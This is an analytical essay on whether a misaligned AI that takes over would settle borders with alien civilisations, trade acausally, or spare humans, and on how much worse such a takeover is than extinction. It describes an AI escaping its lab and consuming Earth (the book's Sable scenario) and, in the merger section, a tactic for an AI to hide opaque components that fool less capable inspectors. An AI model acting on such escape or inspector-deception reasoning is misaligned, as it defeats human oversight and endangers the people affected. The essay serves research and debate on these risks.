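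He doesn't expect generous terms either. If humans had three times as much space as their neighbours, he would probably advise them not to give up a third of their stars to make the shares equal. Such a settlement leaves the border roughly where the two sides met, which favours whoever expanded fastest.

### Whether a misaligned AI would settle too

Soares makes this argument about humans who have aligned AI, but most of it seems to apply also to an AI that has got rid of its humans, because very little of it depends on anyone being kind. His example of a workable neighbour is a race of ant-people who would happily murder humans and lay eggs in their corpses, and who hold back only because the humans are well defended. A misaligned AI could likewise overpower its makers while they were weak and bargain with a neighbour it couldn't overpower. If a third of advanced species lose control to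 their own AIs, some of the neighbours Soares describes are probably misaligned AIs already.

The two claims about technology don't depend on the AI's goals. An AI that wants paperclips has as much reason as anyone to develop the best machines that physics allows, and a galaxy is equally hard to conquer whatever the conqueror wants. Whether galaxies are in fact hard to conquer is a separate dispute about weapons and defences.

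The claim that war is wasteful depends on the two sides' goals. In the example of the 100 galaxies, a certain 50 is better than an even chance of 80 because each extra galaxy is worth about as much as the last. That is true for an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, but not for one whose goal is all or nothing, such as making sure that no other mind survives anywhere within its reach. Half of the galaxies would be worth nothing to that AI, so it would prefer an even chance of winning everything. An AI that wanted to harm other civilisations might count the destruction as a benefit. Such goals are probably rarer than goals that can be met just by using up matter, though that is a guess. Soares goes too far when he expects peace "regardless" of what the two sides ultimately want.

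A neighbour might also doubt that an AI which had betrayed its makers would keep a treaty. This matters less if defence is as strong as Soares assumes, because each side could then protect itself without trusting the other. The neighbour could hate what the AI was doing with its galaxies and still decide that taking them was not worth the resources required.

### The ending of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

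Soares used the same picture in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI. The middle part follows Sable, an AI that escapes from a fictional company. According to SuperSummary's study guide, Sable at first can't make itself much smarter, because training might change its goals. Three years after leaving the laboratory, it understands its own workings well enough to improve itself safely and soon becomes a superintelligence. It turns Earth and the other solid planets into computers, factories and probes.

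The probes take over other stars, where alien life may die before it can develop a civilisation. Distant aliens survive if they have solved their own alignment problem and built superintelligences that share their values. But they can't expand further towards Earth, because Sable already holds the galaxies in that direction. They see what those galaxies could have been and wish that humans had never existed. In this story the border does hold, and it stops the aliens' expansion as well as the AI's.

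In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call the ending their best guess about what is physically possible. They are fairly confident that a superintelligence would get close to the limits of physics, but much less confident about any particular machine in the story. They describe the meeting with aliens, hundreds of millions of years from now, only as a possibility. In support, they say that simple models allow for more than one civilisation, perhaps very far away, and cite the 2021 paper by Hanson's group. The chapter is partly meant to give readers a sense of the stakes. SuperSummary reports that the book offers only one genuine prediction, that humanity would lose to superintelligent AI if the current race continued. The ending therefore illustrates the view about borders but adds no new evidence for it.

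The website also gives a much larger number. In *Losing the Future*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that no disaster on Earth could touch more than "a few billion galaxies". This is compatible with the figure of 70,000 because it is the limit without rivals. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts that limit at about 4 billion galaxies. Borders 250 million light years away would reduce it by a factor of nearly 60,000.

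### What the border protects

Having to negotiate would keep the AI out of its neighbours' space, but the negotiation would come too late to help humanity. The AI would need at least 250 million years to reach a border 250 million light years away, and in the book people start dying within a few years of Sable's escape. *Losing the Future* describes the AI's region after 10,000 years as a sphere 10,000 light years in radius, in which machines enclose every star and nobody is happy about it. The border would be 25,000 times as far from the centre as the edge of that sphere.

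The same borders would also have limited a good human future, so humanity would still lose everything it could have had. The figure of 3.5 millionths is reassuring only to someone who expects the rivals to do something worthwhile with the rest.

Younger civilisations inside the AI's region would have no protection. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another page on the book's website, includes a 2023 parable by Soares in which an AI rips apart the stars that "fledgling" alien civilisations orbit and burns the aliens and their children to death. It then fills galaxy after galaxy with elaborate puppet shows that have no audience. On this view, a species survives only if it can defend itself by the time the probes arrive. Soares's estimate of 250 million light years is about civilisations that can do this, so it can't be used to work out how many weaker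 ones might live closer to Earth.

A powerful neighbour might still care what happened on the AI's side. Soares imagines humans trading with the ant-people to protect a weaker species, the Fuzzies, who live on a planet in the ants' territory. Aliens could try a similar deal with the AI, and one reader of the essay suggested that trade might bring conscious life to an otherwise dead region. But the aliens could protect only what still existed when they arrived. By then humanity would have been gone for hundreds of millions of years, unless the AI had kept some people alive or stored enough information to bring them back.

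## The view that an expanding AI is worse than extinction

Neighbouring civilisations that can't cross an expanding AI's border lose the galaxies behind it. They might have settled those galaxies if a pandemic had killed everyone on Earth instead. For this reason, some writers think that a takeover by an expanding AI would be several times as bad as extinction, even if no humans survived in either case.

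The AI would also destroy the younger civilisations in its region and prevent the evolution of intelligent life that might have appeared later on other planets. Human extinction would do neither. A good human future would displace some aliens too, because it would fill the same galaxies, but humans could decide to leave inhabited planets alone.

### Comparing the two losses

Let a good human future be worth 1 for each unit of space in Earth's region. Aliens would create a value of a in the same unit, and the AI would create m. Let f be the share of the region that aliens would eventually fill if nothing from Earth did. After an extinction, the region is worth fa per unit on average, so the loss is 1 − fa. After a takeover it is worth m, so the loss is 1 − m. The takeover is therefore worse than extinction by a factor of

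(1 − m) / (1 − fa)

The size of the region cancels out. The factor is above 1 whenever m is less than fa, that is, when the AI would create less value in the region than aliens would have.

| Share aliens would fill (f) | Value of aliens (a) | Value of the AI (m) | Loss from extinction | Loss from AI takeover | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | any | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 70% | 1 | 0 | 30% | 100% | 3.3 |
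| 84% | 1 | 0 | 16% | 100% | 6.3 |
| 70% | 0.5 | 0 | 65% | 100% | 1.5 |
| 84% | 0.5 | 0 | 58% | 100% | 1.7 |
| 70% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 65% | 70% | 1.1 |
| 70% | −0.5 | 0 | 135% | 100% | 0.7 |

A reply in the discussion under *Alien colonization of Earth's impact* used the 70% figure to calculate that preventing an AI takeover is about three times as good as preventing extinction. The calculation assumed that aliens are as valuable as humans, that the AI creates nothing of value, and that whoever takes a galaxy first keeps it. The factor drops to about 1.5 if aliens are worth half as much as humans. If aliens would do more harm than good, extinction is the worse outcome, because it would let them take galaxies that the AI would otherwise have taken.

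Setting a to 1 is a strong assumption, because it requires every civilisation that fills the space to do as well as humans who had avoided disaster. Soares guessed that a third of advanced species lose control to their own AIs. If the other two thirds do as well as those humans, a is about 0.67, and the factor for an f of 84% falls from 6.3 to 2.3.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, holds a more moderate view. He thinks control by a misaligned AI is probably somewhat worse than no spacefaring civilisation coming from Earth, because aliens might otherwise use the space, but considerably better than nobody ever making much use of distant galaxies. In the formula, his m is above zero but a little below fa, so the factor is only slightly above 1. If there were no aliens, the factor would fall below 1, and AI control would be the better of two very bad outcomes.

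The formula counts only what happens to the space, so it misses most of the harm to young civilisations. An alien species that never left its home planet would add almost nothing to f, but the AI would still kill it. There could be many such species. In the model behind the 70% figure, the share of civilisations that eventually send probes to other galaxies can be anywhere from one in 10,000 to all of them. At the low end, an AI would overrun thousands of civilisations that would never have expanded for every expanding one it kept out. Anyone who thinks that killing existing people is worse than failing to create new ones should rate a takeover as worse than the table suggests.

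### Where 70% and 84% come from

Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, estimated f by simulating how civilisations spread. The simulation scatters about 100,000 points, each representing a group of galaxies, through a sphere 40 billion light years in radius. Civilisations appear at random and expand at 80% of light speed, and the simulation leaves out any that would already have reached Earth. A point counts towards f if probes from Earth would reach it first and another civilisation would have reached it later.

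On average, Earth's probes got to about 5% of the reachable universe before anyone else. Other civilisations would eventually have filled 64% of that space, and the other 36% would have stayed empty. Finnveden's summary rounds the 64% to "around 70%", the number people usually quote. Using 64% instead of 70% lowers the factor from 3.3 to 2.8.

The value of f varies widely around its average. At Finnveden's median estimate of how often civilisations arise, Earth gets only 0.5% of the reachable universe, and others would eventually have taken nearly all of it anyway. The average is much lower because scenarios where civilisations are rare count for more, since Earth gets far more space in them. Changing the assumptions about when planets form and how long civilisations take to develop moved f between 49% and 81%. When a reader questioned the precision of his estimates, Finnveden said he was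 much more willing to believe a range of roughly 30% to 95%. If aliens are as valuable as humans and the AI creates nothing of value, that range makes an expanding AI 1.4 to 20 times as bad as extinction.

Riché's higher figure comes from *Other Civilizations Would Claim 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* (Riché, 2025). Riché took the number from graphs in Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022), a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk that builds on the model by Hanson's group, rather than running a new simulation. The graphs show the share of humanity's space that nobody else would ever claim. Riché first estimated the average share by eye at 18%, then measured areas in pixels and got 16%, which leaves 84% for others. Riché treats Finnveden's 64% as the conservative estimate. A number read off a graph this way is a fine rough guide, but its second digit means very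 little.

Aliens who arrived later than humans would also find fewer resources, because some stars would have burned out. Riché guesses that this would reduce the resources by about 6%, which lowers the 84% to 79%. That guess depends heavily on where an advanced civilisation gets its energy, because stars like the Sun last only about ten billion years, while small red stars last for hundreds of billions or more.

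If humans died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, which should stay habitable for one or two billion more years. Its descendants could settle the region even if there were no aliens. Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, made this point in a 2023 comment quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (Riché, 2025). He thought one could reasonably put the chance of a new technological species on Earth at 90%, and the chance of aliens settling the same space at 90% too. If those chances are independent, the chance that somebody fills the space is 99%. Preventing human extinction would then mostly change who uses the stars rather than whether anyone does.

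MacAskill offered those percentages as a position someone could hold, and the first is open to doubt. In a written debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen said he found it reasonably plausible that evolution wouldn't produce a technological culture like ours a second time (*Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, Tremlett, 2025). He therefore suggested that an engineered pandemic might be the main way for intelligent life from Earth to end for good.

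### Why the share depends on decision theory

Both estimates of f rely on a way of making decisions that many people reject. Riché finds that without it, f is at most 50% on Cook's model and at most 1% on Finnveden's. A takeover would then be at most twice as bad as extinction, and perhaps no worse, even if aliens are as valuable as humans and the AI creates nothing of value.

Suppose there is an even chance that Earth is alone. If it is, its descendants could have all 20 billion reachable galaxies, and nobody else would ever use them. If it isn't, they could get one billion galaxies before meeting rivals, who would otherwise have filled 90% of that space. On average, Earth's descendants could get 10.5 billion galaxies, of which others would have filled only 0.45 billion, so f is about 4%. The possibility of aliens hardly affects the comparison, even at 50%, because far more galaxies are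 at stake if Earth is alone.

Under causal decision theory, people weigh only the effects of their actions, while under evidential decision theory they also weigh what their choices reveal about the choices of others. In a large enough universe, every person has exact copies on distant planets who all decide the same way, so someone choosing what to work on is in effect choosing for every copy. Finnveden points out that if civilisations arise once in every 10²⁰ stars instead of once in every 10³⁰, there are ten billion times as many copies of us. A person who wants to do the most good in total should therefore act mainly as if civilisations were common. The self-indication assumption, under which one's own existence is evidence that beings like oneself are common, leads to the same choices.

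In the example, suppose the crowded universe contains 1,000 times as many copies of Earth as the empty one. Giving the crowded universe 1,000 times the weight raises f from 4% to 88%, although none of the facts about galaxies or aliens have changed.

Riché argues that people who are unsure which decision theory is right should still mostly follow the evidential one, because far more is at stake if each choice is made for an astronomical number of copies than if it affects only one Earth. Riché admits that this argument isn't fully rigorous. The same reasoning would favour any theory, however unlikely, that put enough at stake. Someone who doubts that copies on unreachable planets should affect decisions here has a fair reason not to treat them as decisive.

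### Aiming at what leaves Earth

In 2025, Riché published a series of posts about what this means for longtermists, people who want to improve the very long-run future. Riché's saturation hypothesis holds that other civilisations would eventually claim most of the resources that humanity's descendants could have had, and the 84% is an estimate of how true it is. The similarity hypothesis holds that these civilisations would create about as much value from each unit of resources as humanity's descendants would. If both are true, it makes little difference whether a civilisation from Earth ever reaches the stars. Riché calls this the existence neutrality hypothesis.

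Longtermists who work on AI usually try to make it more likely that Earth produces a spacefaring civilisation *and* that this civilisation is aligned with good values. Riché proposes that they instead try to raise the chance that it is aligned *if* it exists. For example, out of 100 equally likely futures, an aligned civilisation might settle space in 40, a misaligned AI might do so in 40, and nothing might leave Earth in 20. An aligned civilisation is worth 1 and a misaligned AI is worth 0. When nothing leaves Earth, the region Earth could have settled is worth 0.35 if aliens would fill 70% of it and are half as valuable as humans.

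| Change to ten of the futures | Gain if nobody else would use the space | Gain if aliens would |
|---|---|---|
| Ten extinctions become survivals, half of them aligned | 5 | 1.5 |
| Ten expanding misaligned AIs stay on Earth | 0 | 3.5 |
| Ten expanding misaligned AIs become aligned | 10 | 10 |

Preventing extinctions raises the number of aligned futures from 40 to 45 in 100, but the aligned share of what leaves Earth stays at half. Keeping misaligned AIs at home leaves the number of aligned futures at 40, but they become 40 of the 70 in which anything leaves. This is the reasoning behind Riché's suggestion about training early AIs to stay at home, and Riché's model ranks the three kinds of work in the same order. But the table assumes that each change is equally hard to make, and nobody knows whether that is even roughly true.

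On these numbers, preventing extinction would do harm if fewer than 35% of the resulting futures turned out well, because most of them would send out an AI that shut the aliens out. Riché raises a related worry about safety work that prevents early, weak AIs from causing a catastrophe. Such a catastrophe might destroy both humanity and the AIs, so preventing it could, with bad luck, lower the aligned share of what eventually leaves Earth.

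That conclusion holds only if aliens would do better than we would. If they lose control of their AIs as often as humans do, and are otherwise as valuable, then a falls along with humanity's own prospects. With a 20% chance of a good outcome on both sides and an f of 70%, survival is still better, at 0.2 against 0.14 for extinction. The calculation also leaves out the eight billion people who would die.

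*The Convergent Path to the Stars* (Riché) defends the similarity hypothesis by assuming that humanity is typical unless there is strong evidence otherwise. Critics objected that this is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If people can make humanity's future much better or worse, it is arbitrary to assume that alien futures are worth exactly what ours is worth today. Riché replied that this doesn't matter much as long as the best and worst futures people can bring about differ very little in expected value, say by less than 1%. But then there is also little to gain from improving the future, which is the work Riché wants to shift effort to.

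### Whether extinction would then matter less

Tabarrok (2022), in *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, drew the more sweeping conclusion that human extinction would matter less if we found strong evidence of intelligent life on a nearby planet. The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued that the difference between a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, because only killing everyone destroys the whole future. Tabarrok argued that if other civilisations would take humanity's place, the first 99% of deaths would matter more than the last 1%. He added that risky technologies such as AI and biotechnology would look more attractive, because the harm from disaster would be smaller relative to the benefits of success.

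Including AI in that list was a mistake if the AI would expand. In the replies to Tabarrok, Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, objected that a misaligned superintelligence wouldn't stop at Earth and would threaten every alien in our future light cone. Ryan Carey likewise wrote that AI "could kill aliens". Colbourn overstates the threat if distant aliens can defend their borders, but both are right that an expanding AI removes the replacements Tabarrok was counting on.

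His argument is shaky even for a nuclear war. William Kiely replied that what humanity could create within the solar system alone would far exceed everything it creates on Earth today. If aliens needed 100 million years to get here, a steady population of ten billion people around the Sun, each living for a century, would add up to 10¹⁶ lives in that time, more than a million times the number of people alive now. So the last 1% of deaths would still matter far more than the first 99%, even if aliens eventually took over every star.

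Extinction would also still be a huge loss. If other civilisations would fill 84% of the 70,000 galaxies in the region Soares describes, more than 11,000 would go unused. Finnveden doubted that displacement would change anyone's mind about whether the long-term future matters, but thought it might play a small part in how people divide their efforts. By his figures, if aliens are worth as much as humans, preventing extinction is 36% as valuable as it would be without displacement. If they are worth half as much, it is about 70% as valuable. Work on alignment keeps its full value in both cases. Finnveden's reading of the numbers seems better than Tabarrok's.

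There may also be no other civilisation to use the space if humans go extinct. In a reply to MacAskill that Riché quotes, Ord wrote that he thinks we are more likely to be alone in the affectable universe, though he considered the alternative quite plausible and worth analysing. The Effective Altruism essay on extinction risk adds that any civilisation that does use the space may do worse with it than humans would have.

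Even people who accept a high f might prefer to work against extinction because they can be more confident that its effects will last. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* argues that hardly anything done now predictably affects the world trillions of years ahead, and that extinction is a clear exception. In Tremlett's symposium, Mogensen similarly suggested that efforts to improve values and institutions could easily lose their effect over time. MacAskill answered that some values or institutions might become permanent this century, for example if AIs enforced them, and he thought this quite a bit more likely than extinction. A takeover by an expanding AI whose goals never changed would also be permanent, so this disagreement has little bearing on whether to prevent one. It matters more for the choice between preventing pandemics and improving what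 humanity does if it survives.

### Warning the neighbours

If a misaligned AI would endanger aliens, people could try to warn them. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes broadcasting a warning by radio while humans still control the transmitters. An AI might spread fastest by transmitting instructions for building a copy of itself, so the message would advise aliens not to run or build anything sent from Earth until they had checked who was in charge here. Existing equipment, such as the antennas NASA uses to communicate with distant spacecraft, could send the message.

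The proposal is also meant to help humans. If the warning made aliens harder to conquer, an AI would gain less from a takeover and might be slightly less willing to risk one. Humans could also use the message to ask aliens to treat an AI better if it had treated its makers well, which would give the AI a reason to keep humans alive. The plan has drawbacks, according to the post. Aliens might distrust later messages from humans who had aligned their AI, and the idea is odd enough to embarrass people who work on AI safety.

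The post suggests aiming at the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, because distant listeners would get more notice. If the AI's ships travelled at 90% of light speed, aliens there would have about 280,000 years between the message and the first ship, but this would fall to about 25,000 years at 99% of light speed, the top speed that Armstrong and Sandberg considered.

Readers of the proposal doubted that anyone could use the warning. One said that a civilisation may spend only a couple of centuries between inventing radio and either destroying itself or becoming wiser, so a message would almost never arrive at the right moment, and older civilisations would already understand the danger. Another asked how large a receiver aliens in Andromeda would need, but nobody in the discussion had calculated this. Nobody there knew of a test of whether people could decode CosmicOS, the artificial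 language the post suggests, without being taught it. Others feared that a strong signal would reveal Earth's position to hostile listeners, or would give the idea of building an artificial mind to aliens who had never thought of it.

One of the proposal's defenders accepted that any single message would probably fail but argued for sending many, because they cost little and could save a great deal. This argument is harder to defend if a message could do worse than fail, by provoking an attack or starting another civilisation's AI project, and nobody has estimated whether those harms are less likely than the benefit. The warning also wouldn't help species that haven't yet built a radio, which are the most exposed to an expanding AI.

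## The view that bargaining would save some value inside the AI's region

A misaligned AI that cared about nothing good might still do some good in its region, because others might offer it something in return. Greenblatt guesses that perhaps half the value of a future under misaligned AI would come from acausal trade, in which agents who can never communicate cooperate by predicting each other's actions. The other half would come from the AI's own projects, which he values at very roughly a ninth of what he could achieve with the same resources. If trade added as much again, the total would be a little over a fifth, and a region of 70,000 galaxies would be worth about as much as 15,000 in ideal use. He calls his numbers "incredibly unconfident".

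All of this depends on there being trades that leave both sides better off, and the most obvious trade doesn't.

### When a trade pays

Suppose an AI wants paperclips, its neighbour wants happy people, and each owns 100 galaxies. The AI offers to fill ten of its galaxies with happy people if the neighbour fills ten of its own with paperclips. The swap wouldn't change the total number of paperclips or happy people, so neither side would gain, and any resources used to arrange it would leave both worse off. This assumes that both sides value resources linearly, so that twice as many galaxies are worth twice as much, and that neither cares where the paperclips or happy people are.

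Soares uses this point against a popular hope based on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, in which history keeps splitting into branches. The hope is that humans who succeeded at alignment in one branch might trade with an AI in another so that it is kind to the humans there. Soares replies that the successful humans would be giving up half a universe of good things in their own branch to get half a universe of good things in the other.

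A trade can benefit both sides if one of them values something that can exist in only one place. Nobody can make the original humans, or the real history of Earth, in another galaxy. Suppose the AI would have to give up one star to keep some humans alive, and a neighbour would give up as many as 1,000 stars to keep them safe. Both are better off if the neighbour gives the AI more than one star but fewer than 1,000.

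Diminishing returns can also make trade worthwhile. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, observes that people would much rather be certain of using one galaxy than have a 1% chance of using 100. A civilisation that felt this way would place little value on its last few galaxies, and might trade them for a small refuge for humans in the AI's region. Soares grants that successful humans might buy an asteroid for their counterparts in many failed branches if returns diminish enough and trading itself takes few resources. But a civilisation with thousands of galaxies may already have satisfied every desire that can be satisfied, leaving only the linear ones, which make trade hard.

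The largest gains probably come from arrangements that serve both sides at once. Suppose the AI and its neighbour have one galaxy each, and each values its own galaxy at 1 and the other's at nothing. If they run both galaxies in a way that is 80% as good for each side as having the galaxy alone, each side gets 0.8 from each galaxy, or 1.6 in total instead of 1. They would break even if the shared arrangement were only 50% as good. An AI that wanted metal and a neighbour that wanted starlight might get close to 100%, but nobody knows how often real goals would be that compatible. An AI that wanted every atom in one particular shape would leave almost nothing for anyone else, though one of Soares's readers pointed out that an AI that mainly wanted some shape *not* to exist would leave almost everything.

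The more parties there are, the less each needs to value a shared good for pooling to benefit them all. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* imagines people who can each spend their resources on simulations of themselves or on "consensium", happy and flourishing people whom everyone values. Each person values their own simulations 1,000 times as much as consensium and cares almost nothing for anyone else's simulations. If everyone spends everything on consensium, each person gets a million times as much of it as they could have produced alone. This leaves each of them 1,000 times better off, even though they all value resources linearly. In general, if N equal parties pool their resources on a good that each values at a fraction k of its private favourite, each gets N × k times the value it would have had alone, so pooling is worthwhile whenever k is above 1/N. Two powers at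 a border would need a good that each values more than half as much as its favourite, whereas for a million trading partners anything above a millionth would be enough.

That may be why Greenblatt expects so much from acausal trade, which could have a vast number of participants. But a paperclip maximiser that places no value on the common good has a k of zero, however many partners it has. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes partial moral agreement combined with trade as the most likely route to a mostly great future, but the people trading in that scenario already share some values.

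Bargaining could also reduce suffering in the AI's region, even if the region still contained nothing good. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that people who want to reduce suffering could benefit from compromising with those who have other goals. For example, if an AI's worker minds could suffer, redesigning them might reduce its output by 1%, and a neighbour who cared about their suffering might gladly give the AI resources worth 2% of that output in exchange.

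### At the border, before the border, and with no border at all

Bargaining is easiest to picture at a physical border, where the two sides can inspect what is on offer and hand over territory, and either can stop if the other cheats. But it cannot save anything the AI has already destroyed.

An AI that expects to meet neighbours could start much earlier, by keeping things they might want to buy. The two sides could also agree on a border before either knows where it would otherwise fall. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* explains why an early deal can be worth more. Someone who minds risk less can insure someone who minds it more, and the expected gain from sharing power shrinks as time passes. Suppose 200 galaxies lie between an AI and some cautious aliens, who have an even chance of getting 20 or 180 of them. The aliens might accept a certain 90 instead of a gamble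 that averages 100. An AI with linear values would prefer the other 110 to its own average of 100. Once both sides know who is ahead, the one that is ahead has no reason to sign. But the fastest ships travel almost as fast as messages, so each side would mostly have to guess what terms the other would accept.

An AI and a civilisation too far apart to ever exchange signals can still trade acausally, which relies entirely on each predicting the other. If each cares about what happens in the other's region, each can do something for the other on condition that it predicts the other will do the same. Each could try to predict the other by simulating it, but that simulation would have to include the other's simulation of the first, and so on without end. In *Acausal normalcy*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch says that written arguments or formal proofs work better. Each side can write a self-supporting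 proof about the other that avoids this endless nesting, using constructions related to Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that concern their own provability.

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) doesn't require modelling any particular partner. It applies evidential decision theory to civilisations that reason much as we do, not just to exact copies of us. A comment on Redwood Research's blog gives the example of promises to early AIs. A civilisation that breaks such promises learns that others in its position probably break theirs too.

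The two-galaxy example shows how strong the evidence has to be. Each civilisation can use its own galaxy selfishly, which gives it 1 and the other nothing, or run it in the shared way, which gives each 0.8. Let p be the chance that the other makes the same choice. Sharing then gives an expected 0.8 + 0.8p, and selfishness gives 1 + 0.8(1 − p), so sharing is better when p is above 62.5%. Under causal decision theory, selfishness is better whatever the other does, since 1 is more than 0.8. ECL therefore depends on the same disputed decision theory as the high estimates of how much space aliens would fill.

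If ECL is sound, it applies to a misaligned AI as well. *Implications of ECL* says that people today might influence whether future actors practise it, including in futures with misaligned AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks ECL would be enough to make an AI care "a tiny, tiny bit" about whatever matters a lot to any evolved civilisation. Soares says that ECL has looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has examined it closely, but he hasn't explained why.

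An AI can also have goals that rule out acausal trade. If it cares only about paperclips it has made itself, nobody beyond its horizon has anything to offer it.

### Merging two goals into one

A treaty between two AIs might need policing for ever. They could instead design a single successor that pursues both their goals and hand everything over to it. The successor would look everywhere for arrangements like the 80% galaxy, without negotiating each one.

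If two goals are both linear, merging them by adding their scores with agreed weights can leave one side with nothing. Suppose the weights are equal, a galaxy of paperclips scores 1.00 and a galaxy of happy people scores 1.01. The successor gets the highest total by giving all 100 galaxies to happy people and none to the AI that wanted paperclips. Multiplying the two scores avoids this, because the product of a divided universe is greatest when each side gets 50 galaxies. If all 100 galaxies could instead be used in a way that is 80% as good for each side as its own ideal, both scores would be about 80. The product would rise from about 2,500 to about 6,400, so the successor would choose the shared arrangement.

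Each side also has to check that the successor will do what they agreed. Soares describes how an AI might cheat less capable inspectors by leaving a few opaque parts in its mind, which humans would dismiss as harmless complexity. An alien superintelligence would see that those parts make the AI cooperate only with those clever enough to find the password hidden in them. So two superintelligences might be able to verify a merger even though humans couldn't verify any deal with either of them.

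However, reading the successor's code doesn't show that the other side has given up everything else it controls. An AI with a region 500 million light years across could keep a fleet at the far edge, and a neighbour at the near edge wouldn't see it for 500 million years. So the two might have to merge a few galaxies at a time, so that neither ever had much to gain by cheating, but no one has shown how to do this at such a scale.

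### Bostrom's Hail Mary

Developers could try to build an AI that is easy to trade with. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, proposed this as a fallback in case they ran out of time to give an AI human values. His "Hail Mary" approach is to give the AI a goal that makes it follow the lead of superintelligences elsewhere, in the hope that some of them have values closer to ours.

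One version would have the AI copy whatever it thinks alien superintelligences build. This needs a measure of similarity, which is hard to write down. For example, a crude physical comparison would wrongly rate a cylinder with a large human's size and mass as a better copy of that human than a small human would be. Another version would have the AI work out what instructions an alien superintelligence would send if asked, and then follow them.

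Bostrom's new idea was to use acausal trade. Developers would give the AI a "porous" value, one that concerns a huge volume of space but needs hardly any of it to be satisfied. For example, the AI might want every alien superintelligence to build a "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte data file. Our AI can't build cookies in places it will never reach, but alien AIs can build them there using almost no resources. In return, our AI would give them some influence over what it does here. They could use that influence to help the humans on Earth, whom they don't know about but our AI does.

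The cookie can sit alongside whatever other goal the AI has. Leaving out a negligible term, the AI would maximise

U = U₁(1 + γU₂)

Here U₁ is the AI's main goal, which might be making paperclips, U₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that build a cookie, and γ sets how much the cookies matter. Bostrom says that an AI with 10¹¹ galaxies and a γ of 0.1 would give up as many as a billion galaxies to persuade 1% of alien AIs to build cookies. He then assumes that the aliens capture only 1% of this surplus, that only 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values get only 1% of the weight in their decisions, which would still leave 1,000 galaxies for humans.

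The arithmetic seems to contain an error. Raising U₂ by 0.01 when γ is 0.1 raises U by 0.1%, and 0.1% of 10¹¹ is 100 million galaxies, so humans would get 100 galaxies instead of 1,000. The argument still holds, because a billionth of the AI's resources is still a great deal. In the region Soares describes, that share would supply about 350,000 times the power of the Sun.

The cookie is hard to design because it has to be easy for humans to program and easy for a superintelligence to guess, but hard for a civilisation like ours to find. A superintelligence wouldn't need to guess exactly, since it could build a septillion different files. But if the AI counted every alien AI that built a cookie, aliens would have a reason to make copies of themselves to gain more influence. Bostrom suggests counting only AIs that arose independently, but that would give those AIs a reason to stop others from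 arising. And if many AIs want cookies, each may leave the others to build them. He proposes that a cookie should count only if its maker built it specifically to trade with our AI.

The paper also recommends mixing several candidate values into one goal when developers can't agree on which is right. For example, if they want duck-like things but don't know whether that means walking like a duck or quacking like one, an AI that values both may find something that does both fairly well. This is the same kind of compromise as the 80% galaxy, but between rival theories of what humans want.

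All of these proposals need developers to install a particular goal even though they have failed to install the one they really wanted. They may be easier than full alignment, but they give little reason for hope about an AI that nobody designed to be a good trading partner.

### The cosmic host

Ten years later, Bostrom suggested that an AI might want to cooperate even if nobody had designed it to. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* uses "cosmic host" to mean whoever has the most influence at the largest scale. The host might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, because there would be one if the universe is infinite, if there is a multiverse, or if we live in a simulation.

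The host's members might have norms, much as countries do. Some could enforce these norms through physical contact. Others could model each other's choices and reward whoever complied, which would let them influence regions they can never reach. Humans have little idea what the norms are and little motivation to follow them. A superintelligence would be better at working them out, and if following them left it better off, it would have a selfish reason to do so whatever its goal was. It might then use some of its region as the host preferred and keep the rest for itself.

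Bostrom suspects that the host cares less about what a new AI wants than about how cooperative it is. An AI's cooperativeness might depend on how it makes decisions and on whether a modest amount of resources can satisfy it. If failed alignment tends to produce AIs that have conflicting goals and want unlimited resources, the host may prefer that humans solve alignment. But if alignment failures everywhere produce AIs with the same goal, and the host consists mostly of such AIs, it may welcome another.

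The host could therefore be bad for humans. Its norms might protect species that build superintelligences, or might treat those species as raw material. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea assumes a lot about what advanced AIs want, how rational and expansionist aliens are, and whether such different minds would come to think alike. These assumptions need better support, and the paper is explicitly a draft. It describes how trade could become a general rule, but offers no evidence that the rule exists.

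### Selling humans to aliens

A more concrete suggestion is that the AI might keep humans, or detailed scans of their brains, in case it later meets aliens who want to buy them. This could make sense even if the average alien didn't care about humans, because there could be many civilisations and the AI would need only one buyer.

Preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, according to *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* gives a similar figure for sunlight alone. If an AI surrounded the Sun with collectors, leaving a gap for Earth would lose it 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77.18. Arnault would refuse, and Yudkowsky expects an AI to refuse too.

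Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from similar numbers in his reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, which argues that an indifferent AI would use up the Sun and the biosphere and remove humans before they could build a competitor. Christiano estimates that killing humans would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He argues that with so little to gain, even a tiny reason to keep people alive could be enough, such as a chance of selling them to aliens. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend more than that on respecting gods they don't believe in.

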